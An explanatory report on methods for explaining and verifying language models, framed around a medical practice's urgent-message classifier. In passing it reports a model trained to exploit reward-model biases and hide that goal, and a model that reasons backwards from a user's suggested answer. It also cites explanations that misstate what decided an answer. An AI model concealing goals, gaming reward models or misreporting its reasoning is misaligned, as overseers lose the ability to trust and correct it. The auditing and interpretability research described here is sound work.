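The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used other language models as observers. Its 7,000 pairs of similar cases came from real data sets on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover, so it avoided the broken sentences that deletion produces. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

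But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An explanation like this sounds principled by itself, and only the second case shows that the stated principle didn't decide the answer.

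The findings of Young and of Mayne and colleagues are compatible, because a written explanation can improve predictions on average and still leave out an influence that matters. The engineer can use the explanation for ideas about the fault, but she should test each idea on edited messages before she relies on it. She can also edit the chain of thought. If the model gives the same answer after she deletes half of its reasoning or inserts a mistake, the answer probably didn't depend on the part she changed.

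### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Ribeiro's experiments are among the most encouraging. In one, he trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first was 94.0% accurate on the test set but 57.3% accurate on websites about the same subjects, because it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. The second, trained after he had removed many such words, was 88.6% accurate on the test set and 69.0% accurate on the websites. Anyone who went by the test scores would have chosen the worse classifier. Crowd workers instead saw explanations of six example predictions from each classifier. Between 68% and 89% of them picked the better one, depending on which of four methods was used to produce and select the explanations.

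In another experiment, 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning looked at ten predictions from a classifier for wolves and huskies. Ribeiro had deliberately trained it on pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures for longer without explanations. The fault was also unusually easy to see once the explanation highlighted the snow, but an attribution can't highlight something missing, such as a question that the patient never answered.

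People can also overestimate how far an explanation applies. If they see that "not" counted in favour of one review, they may assume that it always does. Ribeiro therefore developed anchors, rules that nearly guarantee a prediction, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the verdict is favourable". In a user study, people predicted a model's answers on new cases and could decline when they were unsure. Their predictions were right over 97% of the time with anchors, 75% with LIME and 67% without explanations. But they made predictions in only 32% of cases with anchors, compared with 68% with LIME.

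Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with written explanations. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Their predictions improved, though practice may have contributed. When language models made the predictions, the weaker one improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without explanations.

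Explanations can help people predict a model's output without helping them notice its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further, because the explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Si and colleagues (2024) similarly found that people relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations of whether a claim was true when those explanations were wrong. In a study of apartment prices, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021), people who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at spotting its large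 mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

The positive results mostly come from people inspecting a model for faults, often with several explanations side by side. The negative results come from people who had a task to finish and saw one piece of advice at a time, which is closer to the nurse's situation.

An average can hide this difference. In an invented example, a nurse reviews 100 labels, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 85% of the right labels and 50% of the wrong ones, so she makes 76.5 + 5 = 81.5 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right labels and 70% of the wrong ones, so she makes 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 correct decisions. Her accuracy improves by seven points, but she accepts seven wrong labels instead of five.

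## Explaining a model from its internal workings

Most of the explanations described so far come from editing the input or reading what the model writes. The supplier's engineer can also record every number the network computes while it processes a message, because she has the classifier's weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn such recordings into a description of the steps that lead from input to output. A medical practice that reaches its model through an API can't make these recordings itself.

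### Why the weights do not give reasons

Activations are the numbers that the units produce for a given input. Most units respond to several unrelated things, which makes the engineer's job harder than it would be if one unit responded to chest pain and another to prescriptions. One likely reason is that the network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. This is called superposition. The following invented example shows how two units can represent three concepts.

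| The message mentions | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A prescription | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Parking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the first unit has a value of −0.5, the message could be about a prescription or about parking. A later unit can still detect prescriptions by computing −0.5 × first + 0.87 × second, which gives about 1 for a prescription and −0.5 for either of the other subjects. But if a message mentions all three subjects, the values cancel to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

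This makes it hard to describe units one at a time. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, discuss an early attempt in which GPT-4 described every such unit in the older model GPT-2 XL, based on the texts that activated it most. A language model then predicted each unit's activations from the description alone. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect.

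Someone who could read every unit in a model might still find several explanations that fit equally well. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the agreed standards of evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to list the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps compute this function, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

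The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that still give the right outputs when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each and 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

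Increasing the layer size from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, so a language model that does thousands of tasks may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

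How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If the engineer wants to know whether blocking part of the network will remove a fault, any explanation that correctly predicts the effect is good enough. She has a problem if two explanations make the same prediction for every message she has tried but different predictions for the next one.

### Probing and intervening

The simplest way to look for information in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. It is often a logistic regression like the film-review classifier, with activations in place of the six features. Suppose the engineer records activations for 1,000 messages, half of them about children, and trains a probe to predict whether a message is about a child. If the probe is 95% accurate on new messages, the activations contain information about whether the patient is a child,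 but the urgency classifier might not use that information when it labels messages.

To find out, the engineer has to change the activations and observe the output. She can ablate some of them by setting them to zero or to their average value, or patch them by copying in the values from another message. For example, she might run the model on a message about a feverish baby but replace the activations that represent age with those from the same message about an adult. If the probability of "urgent" falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the replaced activations affect the decision.

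A component may matter even if ablating it doesn't change the model's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating either unit alone changes nothing because the other is enough. For the same reason, deleting "excellent" from a review that also contains "wonderful" fails to reveal the deleted word's influence. The researcher can detect A's influence by setting it to 1 when the input is 0, which changes the output to 1. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which combinations of interventions will separate the redundant pathways.

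A positive result can also mislead. An intervention may produce a combination of activations that never arises from real text, and this can switch on a normally dormant pathway. The output changes, but an explanation based on that change describes something the model doesn't do in ordinary use.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a concept that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to find the concepts by itself. It learns a long list of directions, which researchers also call features, and approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

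ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here ĥ is the approximation of h, the list of activations. Each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that feature in the current input, and b is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero. A good autoencoder applied to the two units in the table above would learn three directions and represent a message about parking with only the third.

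The loss doesn't measure how understandable the features are. People, or another language model, name each feature afterwards by reading the texts in which it is strongest. A feature labelled "chest pain" may respond to any symptom in the upper body, and the engineer would only find out if she tried other messages.

### Tracing one answer from prompt to intervention

The engineer may know which features are active without knowing how they lead to the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a commercial model at the time.

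1. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the calculations in parts of the network. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Swapping it in for the original parts produces a more readable replacement model.
2. For a single prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also hold the attention weights fixed at their original values.
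3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight of the connection between them. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They remove features with little effect on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.
5. They label the remaining features and group those with related meanings.
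6. They suppress or activate these groups in the original model, to check that it responds as the graph predicts.

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin", but the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

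Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step affects the answer. According to *ADAG* (2026), other researchers have found a very similar circuit in the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B.

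*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case closer to the medical practice's work. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Asked to name one other symptom to ask about, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia. The graph showed that the model reached this answer through features for pre-eclampsia, a diagnosis it had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model recommended asking about decreased appetite, which fitted its second diagnosis, a disorder of the biliary system.

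These examples were selected from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the replacement model only roughly copies the original. In tests on a smaller research model, the best replacement chose the same next piece of text as the original in 50% of cases. The sample left out cases where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so it was harder than ordinary text. Error terms correct the replacement's outputs for the prompt under study, but the replacement may still compute them differently. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

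The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. When a multiple-choice question asked when World War II ended, the model correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Another prompt was a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. The graph for those words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Patients' typing mistakes are usually milder, but this method may be worst at explaining messages unlike ordinary text.

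Labelling and grouping the features by hand is slow, and *ADAG* tries to automate it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for producing the graphs for popular open-weight models, so the supplier could try the method if its classifier is built on one of them.

### Whether internal methods find faults that simpler ones miss

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that probes limited to a sparse autoencoder's features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations. The tests included kinds of message that differed from the training examples. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against this way of decomposing activations, but it supports the value of access to a model's internals, since the linear probes also relied on them. Sparse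 autoencoder features have still found some commercial use. The interpretability company Goodfire reported in 2025 that Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, was using probes on such features in production to find personal information.

One of the best demonstrations of finding a fault uses a model with a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For example, it learned to add a verse about the poem to the end of a poem. Further training taught it not to admit the goal. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these biases. It was active in all 100 test questions in a chat format, but in only one of them without that format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. Suppression also reduced how often the model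 advised calling the emergency services after an answer about law schools, from 42% to 6% of 50 continuations.

These researchers already knew about the goal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a stricter test with four teams that did not know about it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data discovered the goal, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams used several techniques, including searches of the training data, so the experiment supports giving auditors more access but does not show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

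Researchers can also use attribution graphs to predict a failure. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out a cosine that it couldn't calculate, and the user suggested a final answer. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate result that would fit. Lindsey and colleagues therefore expected a different suggestion to produce a different answer, and it did. When the problem needed only the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested. A tester could have found the same weakness with much less effort by changing the hint, as in the experiments on written reasoning. The engineer needs the graph to find out where in the calculation the hint takes effect.

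### The dead salmon problem

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50.

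*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks can produce plausible explanations even when a network has learned nothing. It cites cases in which researchers obtained such explanations from networks with random weights, using feature attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits.

Its first remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and count how many do as well as the trained one. With B random networks, the p-value is:

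p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If 3 of 100 match it, p is 4/101, or 0.040. The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | BERT | None |
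| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Only the middle layers |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | Later layers, clearly by the end |

For film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did far better than guessing. The test shows that a probe's success can come from information already present in the words. Even a random network gives "awful" and "great" different activations, and the probe can learn from its labelled examples which one goes with praise. Many researchers would have taken the probes' success as evidence that BERT had learned to recognise opinions, but it leaves open whether BERT had done so.

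In the place-name experiment, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The probe could predict about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the word vectors alone (an R² of about 0.45). Passing the vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers increased it slightly.

The paper calls this test a low bar. Beating a random network does not help anyone choose between 45,543 explanations of the same trained network. The paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, with a measure of uncertainty, and also compare their findings with alternatives other than random networks, such as partly trained ones. The Dallas experiment would surely pass the basic test, since a random network would not answer "Sacramento" after a change to a few features, but the result still leaves room for other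 explanations of how the model gets from the state to its capital.

### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, describe activations directly in English. They use two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives a set of activations in place of a word and writes a short description. The second reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards both copies for a close match, which researchers measure as:

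Fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A value of 1 means exact recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports values of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, each for a single layer.

The method has helped researchers find a fault in training data. Descriptions of activations from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated that. Following up, the researchers found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the responses.

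Šekrst and Geld object that the training target measures only whether a description contains enough information to recover the activations, not whether it is accurate. For example, "the patient fears a heart attack" might help the second copy recover the right activations because such messages usually mention chest pain, even if the classifier detects only the words "chest pain". The descriptions are in fluent English because the first copy starts by learning from summaries that Claude wrote and is penalised in training for moving far from that style, neither of which makes the descriptions true.

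The Anthropic researchers tested some descriptions with interventions. In one test, the model was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet and, according to the description, intended to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments reveal a causal connection, but they question the words used to describe it. Activations that appear to represent a belief that the model is being tested might instead represent artificial wording in the prompt, and the interventions would have the same effects in either case.

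Their argument is about what the score can prove, and they do not estimate how often the descriptions are wrong. In the Russian case this hardly mattered, because the engineers could check the training data. An auditor using a description as evidence that a model has no bad intentions has nothing comparable to check.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Developers can also design a model so that part of its calculation is readable. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network converts the input into scores for named concepts, and another part calculates the output from those scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights.

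No suitable list of concepts existed, so the company built one. Its software extracted tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. A separate model then labelled over a trillion pieces of text with these concepts. Steerling-8B has a concept module just before its last layer, which expresses the network's internal state as a sum of concepts plus a remainder for whatever the named concepts do not cover. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum:

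Score of a word = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of the remainder

In an invented example, the model is drafting a reply to a patient, and the word "hospital" has a score of 3.7. The concept "chest pain" contributes 2.1, "emergency" 1.2 and "prescriptions" −0.4, while the remainder contributes 0.8. As in the film-review table, the contributions can be listed by name. A developer can weaken "emergency" and calculate how this step will change, without retraining the model. The developer can also use the model to find similar texts in its training data, which may help to trace the source of a mistake.

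The layers below the concept module are still an ordinary network. The sum shows that "emergency" raised the score of "hospital", but the network might have activated "emergency" only because the patient wrote "as soon as possible". To check this, the developer needs to attribute the activation to words in the input. Steerling-8B is better suited to attribution methods that remove words from the message, because it was trained to fill in hidden words and so has already processed text with gaps.

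To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it, varying the computing power by a factor of up to about a thousand. The module made the models slightly worse, but the difference did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through the named concepts instead of the remainder. The company chose these measures itself and has a product to promote, so independent tests would be useful.

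On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the concept module and how much to less training. A deployer also has to compare Steerling-8B with the best model available for the job, which may be much larger.

The medical practice might find a small concept bottleneck classifier more useful than a general model with 33,000 concepts. The nurses could choose perhaps 30 concepts, such as "chest pain", "happening now" and "getting worse", and label a few thousand messages with them. If the classifier marked "my chest has been tight since lunch" as routine, a nurse might see that it had detected "chest pain" but missed "happening now". She could correct that concept and have the software recalculate the classification.

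## Proving a performance guarantee from the model itself

Probes, attribution graphs and concept scores help the engineer understand how the classifier handled the messages she tried. The practice may want more, such as a proof that the classifier never misses a stroke. Engineers can prove that some programs meet their specifications. A trained network is also a program, and anyone with the weights can follow every step, so it isn't obvious why a proof should be out of reach.

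### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee consists of a property, a set of inputs, and an argument that the property holds for every input in the set. All three are manageable for a program that sorts lists of numbers. The property is that the output contains the same numbers in ascending order, the inputs are all finite lists of numbers, and the argument follows the program's steps.

For the urgent-message classifier, the property to prove would be that it flags every urgent message. But a proof needs a definition of "urgent" that a computer can apply without asking a nurse, and anyone who had such a definition could use it instead of the classifier. The set of inputs is just as hard to define. Nobody can list the messages patients might send, and the set can't be every possible string of characters, because most strings are gibberish with no right label.

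Guarantees are even harder to prove for generated text. A certificate for a classifier often guarantees that the output will stay the same under certain changes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which is about tampering with training data, explains why this is the wrong property for a model that generates text. A reply that no longer starts with "You" may be just as good, while a change from 2.2g to 2.3g could matter a great deal. Each changed word also affects the probabilities of all the words after it.

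Even if we had a property to prove and a set of inputs to prove it for, we could not check every input individually. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces into which software cuts text), there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible 20-token messages. A machine that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. A proof therefore has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once, which requires some knowledge of what the network does with them.

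### Proofs for a model that picks the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task with a clearly defined right answer. Given a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, the model must output the largest. They trained 151 versions of a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose only layer was an attention layer.

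There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a computer can run a model on all of them. This proves an average accuracy of 0.9992 across the 151 models and takes about 2^47, or 140 trillion, operations per model.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the models do the task. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, and it copies the numbers it attends to into its output. Even if the other three numbers are each one less than the largest, the largest gets about 53% of the attention, so the model usually outputs it.

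The second proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. A sequence with several different smaller numbers gives a result between those of simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model is right on every simpler sequence that has the same largest and last numbers as the original and uses only numbers from it, the model must be right on the original too. The computer therefore has far fewer cases to check. A third group of proofs also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. These proofs group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case among them.

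| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2^25 (34 million) | 0.953 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 0.702 |

The models are the same in all three rows, and their real accuracy is 0.9992. The lower figures reflect how much the shorter arguments leave out.

The savings matter more for longer inputs. Using 20 numbers instead of four would give about 10^36 sequences to run, but the work in the second proof would grow only about 25-fold.

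### Why the unexplained parts count as worst cases

If researchers don't know how a part of the network behaves, their proof has to allow for it doing whatever would lower accuracy most. They can't assume the part is harmless just because nobody has seen it do harm.

Suppose the right answer scores 0.5 higher than the closest wrong answer. Two poorly understood parts of the network can reduce this lead, one by up to 0.3 but only when the last number is even, and the other by up to 0.4 but only when it is odd. The two reductions never happen together, so the lead never drops below 0.1 and the model is always right. A proof that leaves out this fact has to subtract both 0.3 and 0.4, which gives −0.2, so it can't show that the model is always right.

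The third row of the table shows a similar result. Gross and colleagues used a technique that splits the effect of one part of the model into an average and a smaller remainder. The average depends only on an input that the part shares with another part. Without this technique, the same kind of proof took about as many operations but guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.349 instead of 0.702. Some cruder variants guaranteed only 0.000003, which is too low to be useful.

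These losses grow when errors pass from one step to the next. The attention calculation multiplies several tables of weights, and Gross and colleagues could approximate each table by a simple pattern with a small error. When they assumed these errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If they are right, better interpretability methods would not always lead to a proof.

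The gap between the guaranteed limit and the actual error grows with depth. Suppose each layer can at most double an incoming error and adds a new error of 0.01. After 12 layers, the guaranteed limit is 0.01 × (2^12 − 1), or about 41, even if the actual error never exceeds 0.05.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to extend compact proofs to real language models. The main obstacle had been the need to write a proof by hand for every model and task. The paper shows how to derive one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single list of features. It tests the idea on a model that writes children's stories and has 33 million weights, about 5,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The bounds were informative for single layers, but the error terms were too large to give a useful bound for the whole model.

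Compact proofs may be more useful for comparing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two research teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other. A proof could be used to score such explanations, since a better explanation should give a higher bound for the same amount of computation. Among the 151 small transformers, the models that fitted the assumed pattern more closely tended to get better bounds from the same type of proof.

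### Certifying that word substitutions don't change a label

Most proofs about text classifiers concern a narrower property called certified robustness. Researchers take one text, list some allowed substitutes for each word, and try to prove that no combination of substitutes changes the label.

Proving a performance guarantee from the model itself is simple for a classifier that adds up a contribution from each word and gives a favourable verdict if the total is above zero. In one invented film review, the contributions add up to 0.7, so the verdict is favourable.

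| Word and contribution | Allowed substitutes | Lowest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" (0.9) | "excellent" (0.8), "fine" (0.7) | 0.7 |
| "acting" (0.2) | "performances" (0.1) | 0.1 |
| "dull" (−0.4) | "boring" (−0.5), "tedious" (−0.6) | −0.6 |

The lowest possible total is 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.2. Since this is still positive, none of the 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 versions of the review gets an unfavourable verdict, and they don't need to be checked individually.

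*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to neural networks. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) also covered changes to single characters.

1. For each word, software collects the vectors of all the allowed substitutes and records the lowest and highest value of each number in them.
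2. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum in the next layer, it combines positive weights with the lowest inputs and negative weights with the highest. It does the reverse to find the highest value.
3. Where the network multiplies two uncertain numbers, as it does in attention, the software multiplies their end points in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest products.
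4. The ranges pass through the network in this way until the software has a range for the final score. If the whole range is on the right side of the threshold, no allowed substitution can change the label.

The ranges can be much wider than the range of values that actually occur. Suppose that two units always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −2 to 2 because it keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't record that their values are equal. This is the same kind of loss of information as in the example with even and odd numbers.

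Jia and colleagues reduced the loss by changing the training. Part of the training loss was the ordinary one, and part was the upper limit on the loss from any allowed substitution, so training favoured networks with narrow ranges. The film reviews in their test had a median of 10^31 allowed versions each. For one type of small network, the results on 1,000 reviews were:

| Training | Accuracy after a search for harmful substitutions | Certified accuracy |
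|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added to the training data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Minimising the upper limit | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that a network gets right in every allowed version must lie between the figures in the two columns. The first figure may be too high because the search might have missed a harmful version, and the second may be too low because the ranges may be too wide. The two figures nearly agree in the last row, but in the middle row the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

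*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) also combines a proof with a search for failures. It notes that bound methods never certify a false claim but may fail to certify a true one, so the lack of a certificate isn't evidence that the model is unreliable.

Making the model more robust lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made training take two to four times as long. Computing 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the search for harmful substitutions took over three hours. On natural language inference, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%, and accuracy on the original sentences fell from 83% to 79%.

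For the medical practice, a certificate would show that the label for a patient's message is stable, but the label could still be wrong. A classifier that searched only for "as soon as possible" would give the same label if someone replaced "numb" with "tingling", because it ignores symptoms. The list of substitutes also needs care. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words linked by a chain of substitutes as the same word, which would have made robustness automatic, but it would also have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good" and "bad". Their guarantee also doesn't cover added or deleted words or typing errors.

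### How far certificates extend to larger models

The networks in those experiments were small, and ranges widen quickly with depth. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable result. They certified a modified BERT model in a different way, called randomised smoothing. Software adds random noise to the model's internal representation of a text many times, and the most frequent label wins. If one label wins clearly enough, mathematicians can prove that a small shift in the representation will not change the winner:

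Distance covered = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of how often the winning label appears, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 1 and p is 0.9, the distance is 1.28. The researchers used interval bounds only for a shallow network at the start, to show that no allowed substitution moves the representation farther than this distance.

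The method certified 90.58% of restaurant and business reviews and 76.45% of film reviews. Because it relies on random samples, each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to any single run. Each text took 30,000 samples, so certifying the practice's 10,000 messages would take 300 million runs.

Smoothing can work without the model's weights. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models for that reason, noting that their size, cost and inaccessible internals rule out many older methods. In one of its examples, a language model changes its verdict on a text when "polite" replaces "thoughtful".

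Proofs that follow the calculation inside the network exist for much smaller models. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write that transformer verification is "at a very early stage". They tested their method on small classifiers and TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) carries certificates through the layers of models up to about the size of GPT-2.

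Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, covered models as large as Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has over two billion weights, but they had to examine each layer separately because the software couldn't yet handle a full model. They also proved a different kind of result, a bound on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the layer it describes when someone replaces words with synonyms. Even after retraining one GPT-2 autoencoder to be more faithful, they could guarantee only that two or three of its 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest. But GPT-2 itself was unstable, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. No proof could certify that the prediction stays the same in those cases, though the new prediction may be just as good.

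A failed certificate can therefore mean that the model is fragile or that the bound is too loose. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) examined how much of this looseness can be avoided. He proved that finding the exact worst case for even one attention head (one set of attention weights) is NP-hard if every number in the input can vary within its own range, so no known method is fast on all such problems, and most mathematicians believe that none exists. The difficulty comes from the multiplication that determines how much one token attends to another when both can change.

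The exact worst case is much easier to find if each token can change only to one of a few listed alternatives, as in word substitution. Ataei gives an efficient method for this, but only for a single attention head. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads in 12 layers, and the inputs to its second layer already depend on every combination of substitutions in the first layer's input. For heads where one of the two tokens was fixed, his bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from standard methods, so earlier certificates were loose partly because of the methods used to compute them.

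### Bounds from the length of a description

Another type of theorem, the generalisation bound, can be proved without explaining what the network does. It gives an upper limit on a model's error on new examples, based on its error on the training examples. Training error alone is a poor guide because the model may have memorised the answers. One way to account for memorisation is to measure how many bits it takes to write the model down.

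If we choose a classifier before looking at n independent examples, the probability that its true error exceeds its observed error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Training chooses the classifier after looking at the examples, so the bound has to hold for every classifier that training might have chosen. There are at most 2^C descriptions of C bits. If we allow a total failure probability of d and divide it equally among them, each gets d/2^C. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this and solving for t gives:

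True error ≤ observed error + √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n)]

This holds with a probability of at least 1 − d. Researchers have to fix the coding scheme and the length C before they see the data. (Otherwise they could invent a code in which their trained model is simply "1".)

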